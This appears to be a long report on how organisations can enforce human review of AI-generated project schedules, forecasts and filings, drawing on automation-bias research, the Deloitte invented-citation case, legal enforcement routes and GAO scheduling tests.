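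The researchers replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones that differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the experts that "the assistant can be wrong" but not that they had planted errors. The analysis compared 26 planted errors with 80 sound scores. For a randomly chosen planted error and sound score, the experts would agree more strongly with the sound score about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they were guessing.

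That figure measures how well the experts could tell the two apart, not the share of errors they would stop, which depends on how doubtful a person has to be before objecting. On the scores the researchers had not altered, seeing the AI's view cut the average gap between the experts' ratings and a reference score from 0.87 to 0.73 points. The person who set the reference had also read the AI's comments, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

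These conditions made errors easier to catch than in a typical project review. The experts had formed their own view first, and the researchers kept only errors that someone could confirm from the video. Errors were also common, since the researchers had altered more than a quarter of the 120 AI scores. Gaube and colleagues argue that whether reviewers catch errors depends partly on how detectable the errors are. A missing patient move in a ward schedule is harder to detect than a score of 5 for a video that deserves a 2.

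The experiment gives some support for having a qualified professional do the checking, but it doesn't show how much the qualification contributed, because no laypeople did the same task. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of research on earlier automated systems, found automation bias in both beginners and experts. Mitchell and colleagues add that experts over-rely on AI especially when the work is slightly outside their field, as when an experienced programmer uses an AI agent to write code in an unfamiliar language. A quantity surveyor who prices hospital buildings well might likewise over-rely on an AI forecast for patient-record software.

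In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people were more likely to resist wrong AI answers if they did well on a short reasoning test or enjoyed demanding mental work, and more likely to accept them if they trusted AI more. A professional licence doesn't certify any of these traits, so it is better evidence that the surveyor could find the error in the ledger than that she will open the ledger to check.

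### Whether rarer errors are harder to catch

A reviewer who finds only one error a year may stop looking. An early experiment on cockpit automation shows how a mostly reliable aid can weaken attention. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes a simulated flight task in which 80 students had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced the events. They knew that the aid sometimes failed and that their gauges were always right.

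The aid gave no alert for six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave instructions that the gauges contradicted, and students followed them 3.92 times on average. Overall, though, students with the aid did better, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7. A tool can therefore improve the average result while making people worse at handling its failures.

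Skitka's experiment compared having an aid with not having one, so it doesn't show what happens as errors become rarer. Lijo offers a mathematical model of that question. Suppose a share q of drafts contain an error, and a worker needs κ minutes on average to find an error that is there. Her chance of finding it within V minutes is:

1 − e^(−V/κ)

An error that she finds takes R minutes to repair. One that she misses costs somebody c minutes later. If she wants to keep the total time as low as possible, she should go on checking until another minute of checking saves less than a minute of later trouble. She reaches that point when the share of drafts with an undetected error has fallen to:

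κ / (c − R)

This expression does not include the error rate q. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and loses 600 minutes if it gets through. On these figures, the worker should stop checking when about 0.85 per cent of drafts still contain an undetected error. The table shows the results of his formulas for four error rates.

| Drafts with an error | Minutes of checking per draft | Share of errors caught | Errors that get through, per 1,000 drafts |
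|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 5 |

In this model, the reviewer catches a smaller share of errors as they become rarer. The number she misses stays the same until errors are so rare that she stops checking, and then it falls as errors become rarer still. A low catch rate therefore doesn't always mean the reviewer was careless.

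The danger arises when the reviewer overestimates the tool. If 10 per cent of drafts contain an error but she believes only 1 per cent do, she will check each for less than a minute and let through about 85 errors per 1,000 drafts instead of 8.5. Because she checks so quickly, she will also seem very productive.

The time needed to fix a missed error matters just as much. If a fix takes 100 hours instead of 10, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft even when only 1 per cent are wrong, and she would then catch about 92 per cent of the errors. The model counts those hours no matter who works them, but a real reviewer may ignore work that falls on another department three years later.

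Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each brief against company filings. When he told the reviewer that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs. It let none through when it knew the true rate. The reviewer was a single AI model following explicit instructions about costs, so the test is not direct evidence about people. An experiment on human reviewers would have to vary the error rate while keeping the documents and the stakes the same.

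The model strengthens the sceptics' case against reviewing everything, because it implies that a sensible person would stop checking once errors were rare enough, even if she had time to continue. But she can't safely stop until she knows the error rate. In Lijo's example, she would have to check 352 drafts thoroughly and find no errors before she could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 0.85 per cent.

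### What people have to answer for

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that participants in a similar simulated flight task made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. If a PMO analyst's manager asks only whether she has cleared all 120 reports, she is accountable for speed rather than accuracy.

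The result was weaker with professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights with automation failures and told some of them they would be accountable for their performance. This made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern after the experiment, and it doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the checking, since careful pilots may do both.

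One possible explanation is that most professional pilots already feel accountable, so an experimenter can do little to increase that feeling. If so, being named on the trust's form might make a junior planner check harder, but not a chartered surveyor who already worries about her licence.

A later experiment found a benefit under narrower conditions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was either 60 or 80 per cent reliable. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but making students accountable removed the difference. The sample was small, and people using an aid that is wrong four times in ten are often reminded to check it. None of these accountability experiments involved generative AI. Among the chatbot studies, Shaw and Nave's payment of 20 cents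 for a right answer comes closest to accountability, but it is different from having to explain an error to a sponsor.

The evidence is encouraging for supporters of a single accountable owner, but in all three experiments the people who had to answer for the result were also the ones looking at the screen. That is not the case when a sponsor answers to the trust's board while a cost engineer reads the forecast. Making the sponsor accountable might lead him to choose a better engineer or give her more time, but these experiments suggest that the engineer should also have to explain her findings to someone who will ask how she reached them.

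They don't isolate the effect of naming someone. A RACI chart lets the PMO see whom to ask, but if nobody asks, the named person is in much the same position as the participants who were not held accountable. Similarly, in Skitka's NASA report, students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for a task tended to make more errors, though this too is a correlation.

### A second person and an order to verify

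Skitka also tested whether two people do better than one. In the second experiment in the NASA report, also published as *Automation bias and errors* (2000), 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. One member of each pair operated the controls, and the other helped watch for events while doing multiplication problems. Both knew they were responsible for monitoring.

The pairs did no better than the individuals. Across the whole experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. If each member of a pair had independently missed 1.85 events, both would have missed the same event only about 0.6 times on average, so the second person seems to have added little or nothing.

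In a parallel simulation, professional pilots working in pairs also relied too much on automation. No pilots worked alone, so the study can't show whether having a partner helped.

This is a reason not to ask a second colleague to look over the same AI output, especially one with other work to do. It is weaker evidence against independent review, because the students shared a screen and a duty. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. In Dong and colleagues' study, experts rated each video before seeing the AI's score, but no comparison group saw the score first, so we can't tell how much rating first helped.

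The crew experiment also tested the most common instruction in guidance on AI, which is to check its output. Skitka told some students that they could check the aid against their instruments and others that they must. Half of all participants also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. Neither the requirement nor the prompt significantly reduced errors. Students who had to verify followed an average of 3.31 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those who could choose, so a larger experiment might have found a small benefit.

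A third group learned about the two kinds of error that people make with automation and how to avoid them. They followed 2.59 of the aid's wrong instructions on average, a significant improvement, but missed as many unannounced events as the other groups. The review of earlier automation research concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is compatible with that, since the trained students still followed the aid in more than four of every ten cases where it was wrong.

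Another of Skitka's studies helps to explain why. She asked 70 students to imagine flying a plane with a damaged engine, where the computer and the gauges indicated different engines. Each student made 18 choices, knowing how reliable each source was. On average they favoured neither source, although some students consistently preferred one. Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulator had probably not looked at the gauges, rather than looking at them and believing the computer anyway.

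These decisions were hypothetical, and a real reviewer might still defer to a confident AI forecast. But the finding gives some reason to hope that a cost engineer who opens the current ledger and sees a higher steel price will believe the ledger over the forecast. If she is only told to "verify the forecast", she can decide that she already has without opening the ledger.

### An experiment a PMO could run

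The trust's PMO could use one week's reports to test the effect of naming a reviewer. It would choose 120 old status reports, each with about 40 figures that it has since confirmed, and change 2 per cent of the figures to create 96 errors. It would need 24 reviewers, some borrowed from other trusts, to check ten reports each at 20 minutes a report, so that two people review every report separately.

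Half the reviewers would be told only that their team must review the reports. Each of the others would be named as the reviewer of ten reports and would know that she had to explain her findings to the sponsor. In each half, six people would choose their own method and six would have to match every figure to the ledger. Each report would go to one named and one unnamed reviewer, so that both halves faced the same 96 errors.

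The PMO would record how many errors each person found, how many correct figures they questioned, how long they took and whether they opened the ledger. It could then estimate the effect of naming someone separately from the effect of giving them a method.

If the unnamed reviewers caught 40 per cent of the errors and the named ones 60 per cent, an experiment of this size would have roughly a four in five chance of detecting the difference, assuming each error was a separate test. The real chance would be lower because some people are better reviewers than others. Adding reviewers would help more than giving the same people more errors to find.

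The same results would show whether a second reviewer finds different errors. With those catch rates, about 23 of the 96 errors would get past both reviewers if their misses were independent. If 35 got past both, the reviewers would share blind spots.

People who know they are in an experiment may check more carefully than usual, so the catch rates would probably be higher than in normal work. Rarer errors would also take longer to test. If only one figure in 200 were wrong, the PMO would need 480 reports to get the same 96 errors, and reviewing them would take 320 hours instead of 80. The PMO should remove some facts from the reports as well as changing figures, because a reviewer who matches every figure to the ledger could still miss a late delivery that the report doesn't mention.

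## What makes a review duty enforceable

Standards, court rulings and research on human review suggest that a review duty needs five things to be enforceable: a named person, a defined act of checking, the means to do it, a record, and a consequence for skipping the check. The means include competence, time, access to evidence and the power to refuse. These requirements mostly come from different sources. For example, UK government practice is strict about naming a person, while North Carolina's engineering board is more exact about what that person must be able to do.

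### What happens when a part is missing

Suppose the hospital trust requires a named drainage engineer to check its flood statement before filing it. She must find every source the statement cites, recalculate the peak run-off, and write down what she checked and found. She has two days, access to the survey archive and the power to hold back the filing. If she leaves no record, the trust does not file the statement and her manager asks her why she left none. The table shows what happens when each part of this rule is removed in turn.

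| Missing part | How the duty fails |
|---|---|
| Named person | Two engineers each assume that the other did the check. |
| Defined act | The rule says "review the statement". The engineer reads it, finds it plausible and has complied. |
| Competence | The named person works in finance. She notices that the 2019 survey is missing but can't judge the run-off figure. |
| Time | The statement arrives an hour before the deadline, and she checks two of its fifteen sources. |
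| Access | She can't open the archive, so an invented survey looks the same as a real one. |
| Power to refuse | She reports that the survey doesn't exist, and the project manager files the statement anyway. |
| Record | She says that she checked, and nobody can confirm or disprove it. |
| Consequence | The form stays blank, the statement goes out and nobody asks about it. |

The consequence can be a delay rather than a punishment. Holding back an unchecked statement delays the sponsor, which gives him a reason to make sure the check happens. The consequence should follow any missed check, even if the statement turns out to be correct. If the trust acts only when an error comes to light, an engineer who skips twenty checks without any errors being found learns that skipping them has no consequences.

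### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and IT system for penalising jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte had to check independently whether the system's code matched the law and the department's policy.

Deloitte (2025) later explained its use of AI in a letter to the Department of Finance. The employment department had approved a set of ChatGPT-based tools for analysing the code. At the end of the review, the team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house AI platform, for two "publishing related tasks": shortening a summary of a court case, and completing and formatting the citations. A chatbot can invent missing details when it completes a citation, though the task may have sounded clerical.

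Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that an official looked at the footnotes three days before delivery and reported broken links in eleven of them as formatting issues. The timetable gave Deloitte one day for edits and formatting and had no step for checking sources. Nobody seems to have treated the broken links as a reason to look further, though a broken link doesn't prove that a source is invented.

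Deloitte dated the final report 4 July 2025. Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford with a book he had never heard of. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) quotes him as saying he "instantaneously knew" the book was either an AI invention or "the world's best kept secret". A journalist raised this and other errors with the department on 22 August.

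That evening Deloitte told the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Six footnotes had cited different page ranges of one invented book. Deloitte replaced the book in all six with a genuine chapter that Crawford co-wrote, and gave no page numbers. This looks more like finding a source to fit the text than checking the text against a source. Five days later the journalist asked about a quotation from a federal judge, which Deloitte had attributed to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

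The department also checked the references. Its spreadsheet has a row for each one, with a finding of "Accurate" or "Review required" and usually a link to the source. The checker identified a Senate report credited to the wrong committee and could not find several sources. However, the checker marked two footnotes as accurate although they seem to cite the same work, once as a book chapter and once as a journal article. The department also seems to have checked whether each source existed, but not whether it supported the sentence that cited it.

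In a letter of 8 September, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. It argued that this payment depended on a report of professional quality, and that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. It also disputed Deloitte's claim that it had told the department what caused the errors. According to Accounting Times' *Partner responsible for Deloitte AI bungle reportedly leaving the firm* (2025), Deloitte had charged A$440,000, so the repayment was about 22 per cent of the fee.

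After a review directed by its chief risk officer, Deloitte sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a corrected report on 26 September. It said that the findings and recommendations had not changed and that the report now disclosed the approved code-analysis tools. Its list of changes did not mention disclosing the tools it had used on the citations. The department published this version in October and replaced it on 3 February 2026. The web page for the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) attributes the February update to "identified corrections" but doesn't list them.

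In Deloitte's *Apology* (14 October 2025), chief executive Joanne Gorton wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Six weeks earlier, the firm had told the Department of Finance that staff reviewed the AI output and corrected some of its errors but missed others. Both accounts could be true if someone read the output without comparing it with the sources. Gorton added that "appropriate actions" were under way, but did not say what they were or whom they concerned. *Accounting Times*, citing the *Australian Financial Review* of 3 December, reported that the partner responsible was "retiring" from the partnership. Deloitte has not publicly confirmed that this was a penalty.

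### Australia's clauses on suppliers' use of AI

The Australian government published optional model contract clauses on AI on 17 March 2025, after it had hired Deloitte but before Deloitte delivered the report. AGS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025), by the government's lawyers, explains that under these clauses a supplier must get the buyer's approval for its use of AI, check that the outputs are accurate and reliable, and keep detailed records.

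The Department of Finance has put similar clauses into the work orders for two panels of approved suppliers, including the one through which the employment department hired Deloitte. An agency first decides whether to allow AI. If it does, the supplier must describe which systems it will use, how and to what extent. The supplier may then use only the approved systems, and must check the quality of their outputs and keep detailed records of their use. According to the Oberon Review, an Australian newspaper, the government also planned a clause making contractors fully responsible for their work whether or not they used generative AI.

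The approval clause would have helped in the Deloitte case. When the employment department asked for a refund, it relied on the quality of the report and on Deloitte's internal policy. Under the new clauses, running the citations through an unapproved tool would break the contract even if every citation was correct.

The checking and record clauses are weaker. Mallesons' *The DTA's Model AI Clauses* points out that the model clause requires checks on the AI system to ensure that its outputs are accurate, which a supplier probably can't guarantee. A supplier can, however, check the work it delivers. The model clauses also require records of the systems used, how the supplier used them, the data they handled and the other systems they interacted with. They don't require a record of the check itself, so a supplier could fully document its use of a chatbot without recording whether anyone confirmed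 that the books it cited exist.

Mallesons also notes that the duty to hand over records applies only while the supplier is using AI to deliver the services. The errors in Deloitte's report came to light seven weeks after the date on its cover, when such a duty might already have ended.

| Part of the test | Deloitte's report | A work order with the new clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Named person | No checker publicly identified | The supplier is bound, but the clauses don't appear to require a named checker |
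| Defined act | Training told staff to review outputs against source materials | "Quality assurance checks", with no method in Finance's summary |
| Means | A library catalogue and the court order would have exposed the inventions; the time available is unknown | Left to the supplier, though the agency can ask for particular skills or qualifications |
| Record | Deloitte said a review took place, but not who checked what | Records of AI use, but not necessarily of the checks |
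| Consequence | Repayment, after an outsider found the errors | Contract remedies for using an unapproved tool or omitting the checks or records |

The first column is based on incomplete evidence. Officials removed most people's names before releasing the letters, and Deloitte may have internal records that it has not published. The defined act seems to have been the strongest part of Deloitte's arrangement, because anyone who followed the training and looked for Crawford's book would not have found it.

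An agency can fill most of the gaps when it writes the order. For example, it could require a named researcher to find each cited source, confirm that it supports the sentence citing it, and send a list of the completed checks with the final draft. It could also make the last payment depend on receiving that list, since withholding a payment is easier than asking for it back. The Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government* (2026), a guide for agencies, already recommends linking payments to milestones.

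Finance can also suspend or remove a supplier from the panel. The Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026) describes how Finance suspended a research company, McNair yellowSquares, for about a year over other misconduct. A suspended supplier cannot receive new orders through the panel, so Deloitte had much more to lose from a suspension than one instalment. The same briefing lists consultancy contracts worth about A$7.5 million each that Deloitte held with the defence and education departments. In December 2025, Finance was reviewing Deloitte's listing as an approved supplier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). The outcome is not publicly known.

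### Discipline by an employer

The trust's own planner is bound by her employment contract, not by the trust's contract with a consultant. In the UK, employees must take reasonable care in their work and follow lawful, reasonable instructions. If the trust tells the planner to compare every AI-drafted schedule with the scope document and she doesn't, it can warn her, and it may be able to dismiss her if the failure is serious or repeated.

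The employer has to follow a fair process. Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes, publishes a code under which employers should investigate, tell the employee what she is accused of, hear her side and allow an appeal. An employment tribunal can raise compensation by up to 25 per cent if the employer unreasonably ignores the code.

A specific instruction makes the investigation easier. If the trust told the planner to tick off each item in the scope document and save the list, the investigator can ask for the list.

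This route can be quick, but only if the employer wants to use it. A trust that benefits from fast schedules may show little interest in missed checks until one embarrasses it. The employer also decides how much time the planner gets and then judges whether she used it properly. If the sponsor told her to skip the check, she cannot discipline him.

### Suing for negligence

A client that loses money because a professional checked something carelessly may be able to sue. In England, the client would have to prove that the professional owed it a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent member of the profession and caused the loss. A contract for professional services will usually also require reasonable care and skill. If the work involved an AI output, a court would probably ask what a competent professional would have checked before relying on it.

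The loss can be hard to prove. Suppose the trust's consultant fails to notice that the £48.3 million forecast uses old steel prices, and the building costs £52 million. The trust might have paid £52 million for the same building even with a correct forecast, so it has not necessarily lost the £3.7 million difference. It would need to show that a correct forecast would have led it to act differently, such as by choosing a smaller building.

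Negligence law gives no remedy for a missed check that does no harm. It might not have helped the Australian department much, since Deloitte maintained that its findings still stood. The department claimed repayment under the contract instead, so it did not have to show what loss the invented references had caused.

The client would normally sue the consultant's firm, which is more likely than an employee to have insurance. Suppliers on the Australian panel, for instance, must hold professional indemnity cover of at least A$2 million per occurrence. But an employee can be personally liable. In *Merrett v Babb* (2001), the Court of Appeal held an employed surveyor liable to a homebuyer for a negligent valuation after his firm had failed.

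Claimants in England generally have six years to start a case, and sometimes longer if the damage was hidden. This long period suits construction projects, where a forecasting error may take years to surface. But the threat of a lawsuit that could come years later may feel remote to someone deciding today whether to open a ledger.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for certain "high-risk" AI systems, whether or not anyone has suffered a loss. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) calls Article 14 of the Act a "central safeguard" for these systems. The article requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, reject or override it, and stop the system.

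Article 26(2) requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The Act is stronger on the means than on the other four parts of the test. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, although the article doesn't mention it.

The Act is less specific about how overseers must check outputs. An organisation could appoint a competent overseer without requiring her to compare each output with outside evidence. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, however, at least two competent people must in most cases separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Deployers of high-risk systems must also keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months, but a log may show only that someone opened an output. Breaches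 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, though each member state decides how far it will fine public bodies.

Most planning and forecasting tools fall outside the high-risk class because the Act classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose. Its high-risk list covers uses in areas such as education, employment, policing, migration and access to essential services. Predicting how much a hospital will cost to build is not on the list, even though a bad prediction could cost millions. But a tool used as a safety component in running a power or water network could be high-risk.

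Tools that manage people are more likely to qualify. The list includes systems intended to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics, or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. An AI tool that schedules refit tasks at a Dublin hospital is probably outside the class if it sorts them only by which task depends on which, but probably inside if it also gives urgent jobs to the fitters it rates as fastest. A dashboard that scores planners by how often they finish late is probably inside too.

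The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that do a narrow procedural task, but not if they profile people. A project team could therefore take on oversight duties by switching on a staff-rating feature in its ordinary planning software. The team's employer would also have to inform the affected workers and their representatives before the feature is used.

The duties for these listed uses apply from 2 December 2027. They will rarely bind a UK hospital trust, although the Act can cover organisations outside the EU if their system's output is used there.

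### Who can enforce the duty, and how fast

| Route | Who can enforce it | Against whom | What has to go wrong | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The client | The supplier | The supplier breaks a term | Often weeks; Australia's employment department asked for repayment 17 days after the journalist's first query |
| Employment | The employer | The employee | She fails to follow an instruction or take reasonable care | Often weeks |
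| Negligence | A person or body that was owed a duty and suffered a loss | Usually the firm, sometimes an employee | Careless work causes the loss | Often years |
| Professional discipline | A professional body or licensing board | A member, licensee or regulated firm | Someone breaks its rules | Often more than a year |
| Court sanctions | A judge | Usually the lawyer who signed | The filing is false or unchecked | Often months |
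| EU AI Act | National authorities | The provider or deployer | A high-risk system lacks the required oversight | From 2 December 2027 |

For an ordinary schedule or forecast, the practical way to enforce a review duty is usually through a contract or the reviewer's employment. Both let an organisation act on a missed check before the omission causes damage. They can also work together, as when the trust holds a consultant's firm to its contract and the firm holds its engineer to her instructions.

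Neither route gives the project team much power over its own sponsor. If the sponsor sends the trust's board an unchecked forecast, only someone above him can impose a consequence. The board could do so by refusing to consider the forecast without a record of the check.

### When punishing the reviewer is unfair

Any of these routes could lead to a penalty for someone who had no realistic chance of doing the check, such as the PMO analyst with five minutes for each status report. It would be wrong to punish her for missing checks she had no time to do, but it could be fair to punish her for recording comparisons she never made, since an honest entry takes no longer than a false one. Even then, her employer should consider whether managers pressed her to keep the log complete.

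The analyst's silence about the workload is harder to judge. If the head of the PMO already knew that a proper check takes 20 minutes, a warning from her would have told him nothing new. If only she knew, she should have told him. But if the last person to complain lost their job, she had little real opportunity to speak up. Likewise, a reviewer has little real opportunity to refuse if the power to do so exists on paper but nobody can safely use it.

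Excusing reviewers who lacked time might encourage careless ones to claim they were too busy, but the organisation can test that excuse if the head of the PMO recorded the expected workload and hours before the tool went live. A reviewer who had two clear days for one forecast would have a weak excuse, and a manager who allowed five minutes would have to explain why.

Baum and colleagues argue that someone who sets an AI agent's rules in advance should be answerable for what it does, even without being at fault, because that person had the chance to take precautions. The reasoning also suits a sponsor or PMO head who chooses the tool, the volume of work and the deadline, so there is reason to look at them first. It applies much less to an analyst who controls none of these. Being answerable here means having to give an explanation, which is a lighter burden than a fine or dismissal.

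It is easier to justify making a firm pay without finding any individual at fault, because the firm sets its own prices and staffing. Deloitte returned the final instalment without publicly identifying who made the mistake. The person who ran the citations through the chatbot may have seen the job as formatting. Disciplining that person would be fair only if someone had made clear that the results needed checking against the sources and had allowed time for it. Deloitte's account of its training suggests that staff knew about the check, but the firm has not said publicly how much time they had.

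## Which role should check which output

A project can combine the four views by assigning each check and decision to a named person. The table does this for six common outputs.

| Output | Preparer | Verifier | Accountable owner | Independent checker | When to add the independent checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project schedule | Planner | Manager who will run the work | Project manager | Planner from the PMO or another project | Before the schedule goes into a contract or sets a public date |
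| Cost or completion forecast | Cost engineer or planner | A second cost engineer or planner who knows similar projects | Sponsor | Estimator who reports to the finance director | Before the forecast supports a funding request or a contract |
| Programme benefits or dependency report | Programme analyst | For a benefit, the manager whose service must deliver it; for a dependency, the managers at both ends | Programme sponsor | Analyst from outside the programme | Before anyone releases money or closes a service because of the report |
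| Portfolio ranking | Portfolio analyst | Analyst who can open each project's source data | Chair of the portfolio board | Finance or audit reviewer with no project in the ranking | Before the board stops a project or moves its money |
| Filing | Author of the draft | Professional qualified in the subject, who also signs where the law requires it | Sponsor | Professional from another team or firm | When an error would be costly or dangerous and the organisation couldn't easily withdraw the filing |
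| AI agent's change to the live plan | Planner who runs the agent | Manager of the work that would move | Project manager | Planner from the PMO | When the change moves a promised date or triggers an order or notice outside the project |

Job titles vary, so each organisation would fill in its own and then add names. It should use one version throughout because, as Walch points out, one team may treat AI outputs as recommendations while another in the same organisation assumes they are complete.

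Someone from the service concerned should verify benefits reports, because the programme's own figures can't show whether a benefit is real. If an AI report lists a saving of 2,000 staff hours a year from a new booking system, the clinic manager knows whether she can cut those hours and whether another project has already claimed them. When one project depends on another, the managers of both should check the dependency. One project may promise its software in May when the other needs it in March, so each manager should confirm her own date.

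A portfolio ranking can be less certain than it looks. Suppose a board can fund five projects, and the fifth scores 71.2 and the sixth 70.9. If rerunning the tool moves the scores by two points, the ranking is not a good reason to prefer the fifth project. The verifier should rerun the tool and vary the scoring weights slightly before the board relies on the cut-off.

### The rules behind the table

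The verifier should be the person best placed to notice that the content is wrong, regardless of rank. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, applies a similar idea to schedules. Under GAO's *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015), the people responsible for each activity estimate its duration. If a scheduler makes the estimate instead, those people must find it acceptable. An AI-drafted duration needs the same agreement from someone who knows the work.

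The preparer of a material output should not also be its verifier. GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards* include "segregation of duties" (dividing a task so that no one person controls all of it) among the controls for public bodies. This is especially useful with AI because the preparer chooses the tool's data. A preparer who gives it the wrong ledger may well check the answer against the same ledger.

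Only one person should own the decision, even when several people check the output. If the verifier and the independent checker disagree, the owner should see both findings and decide. The checkers also need separate tasks. When Gaube and colleagues wrote out the oversight arrangements for an AI hiring system, they found that two appointed overseers might each leave the job to the other.

An output should get more checking the more an error would cost and the harder it would be to reverse. The preparer can check a trivial output, a material one needs a separate verifier, and one where an error would be both expensive and hard to reverse also needs an independent checker. The cost of producing a document is a poor guide to how much checking it needs. A letter giving notice of a claim takes ten minutes to draft, but the organisation could lose its right to the money if the letter is sent to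 the wrong address.

An output can also become material after someone has prepared it. A rough schedule for a team meeting may not need a separate check, but it needs one if a forecast for a funder later relies on it.

### Checking a plan

GAO's guide predates generative AI, but its tests apply to any schedule, whether a person or an AI drafted it. GAO's *Ten Best Practices* summarises the tests. Those on scope, dependencies, calendars, resources and the critical path are the most useful for checking an AI draft.

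The verifier should start with scope, because a missing activity undermines every later check. She compares the schedule with the scope document, checking that each item in the document has at least one activity and that each activity belongs to an item. GAO's *Appendix II* lists questions for auditors, including whether the schedule covers the client's work as well as its contractors'. A tool that drafts a schedule from a contractor's proposal could easily omit the three weeks the client needs to approve the drawings.

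For dependencies, scheduling software can list every activity that has nothing before it or nothing after it. Normally only the first and last activities should appear on it. GAO's *Common Barriers to a Valid Critical Path* describes two schedules for a US immigration programme that would have failed this test. In one, more than 60 per cent of the remaining activities had missing or incomplete links, and in the other 40 per cent had missing links. Without a link, a delay to one task doesn't move the tasks that depend on it, so the schedule can keep showing the old completion date. A start date typed in by hand can have the same effect.

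Calendars set the days when work can happen. A four-day task that starts on a Thursday ends the following Tuesday if the team works Monday to Friday, but ends on Sunday if it works every day. The verifier should compare each calendar with the document that fixes the working times, such as a site permit or a contractor's shift pattern.

GAO illustrates resource limits with two homeowners choosing subcontractors. The order of the tasks would let them make several choices at once, but the pair would then have 40 hours of work in a single day. Spreading their 88 hours over two weeks delays nothing, because they are waiting 20 days for a building permit. Software can spread work automatically, but GAO wants planners to examine the result, because the software may hold back a task until every worker is free, even though some could have started. GAO also estimates that people are productive for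 only 60 to 80 per cent of an eight-hour day, so a plan that fills all eight hours is too tight.

The critical path is the longest chain of dependent activities, and it sets the earliest possible finish date. Other activities have float, which is how far they can slip without delaying the project. In one release of a US air traffic programme, GAO found seven activities with more than 1,300 working days of float, or about five years. Float that high suggests that links between activities are missing. The verifier can test the critical path by adding ten working days to one of its activities. If the finish date hardly moves, either the activity isn't critical or something else, such as a fixed date, is holding the finish in place.

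In GAO's *A Process for Creating and Maintaining Reliable Schedules*, schedulers, managers and subject experts validate the critical path together. The verifier in the table would convene them but remain responsible for completing the check.

Reading an AI tool's explanation is not enough to check its schedule. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Workload Mapping and Scheduling* (2025), language models assigned computing tasks to machines. Every model's schedule covered all the tasks, but only about half the models kept strictly to the constraints. Eighteen gave coherent step-by-step reasoning, sometimes alongside errors in arithmetic or dependencies. Newer models may make fewer errors, but a fluent explanation is still weak evidence that the dates are right.

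An AI draft can also look sound after repair and still contain faults. *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026) tested 162 AI-written programs for scheduling factory work. As generated, 58 reached the reference result, and none of the others produced a workable but worse schedule. After the researchers corrected only the coding errors, 121 programs reached the reference result, but seven others produced workable schedules that were worse than it. Six were worse by 2 to 8 per cent and one by a factor of two. The repairs had exposed mistakes in how those seven programs described the problem. Factory scheduling differs from project planning, but this finding is a good reason to recheck a whole schedule after fixing an obvious fault in it.

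### Checking a forecast

The verifier should first find the date of the newest data behind the forecast, using the data itself rather than the date on the report. She can then list what has happened since that date, such as price rises, approved changes and late deliveries, and consider whether any of it would change the forecast.

A reviewer can quickly test a completion date by comparing the pace it requires with the team's pace so far. In one of GAO's examples, a team has finished an average of 15 activities every two weeks but would have to finish 30 every two weeks to meet its date. GAO calls such a schedule "most likely unrealistic".

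Next, the verifier should compare the forecast with the final results of similar past projects. GAO recommends keeping the "as-built" schedule, which shows what happened, partly so that planners can use it for later estimates. For costs, the verifier can divide each project's final cost by the forecast made at the same stage. If seven similar projects have ratios of 0.97, 1.02, 1.06, 1.12, 1.15, 1.24 and 1.41, the middle ratio is 1.12. Applying that ratio to a new forecast of £10 million gives a final cost of about £11.2 million, and the lowest and highest ratios give £9.7 million and £14.1 million. She should choose the comparison projects before seeing the forecast, or she may be tempted to leave out the ones that make it look wrong.

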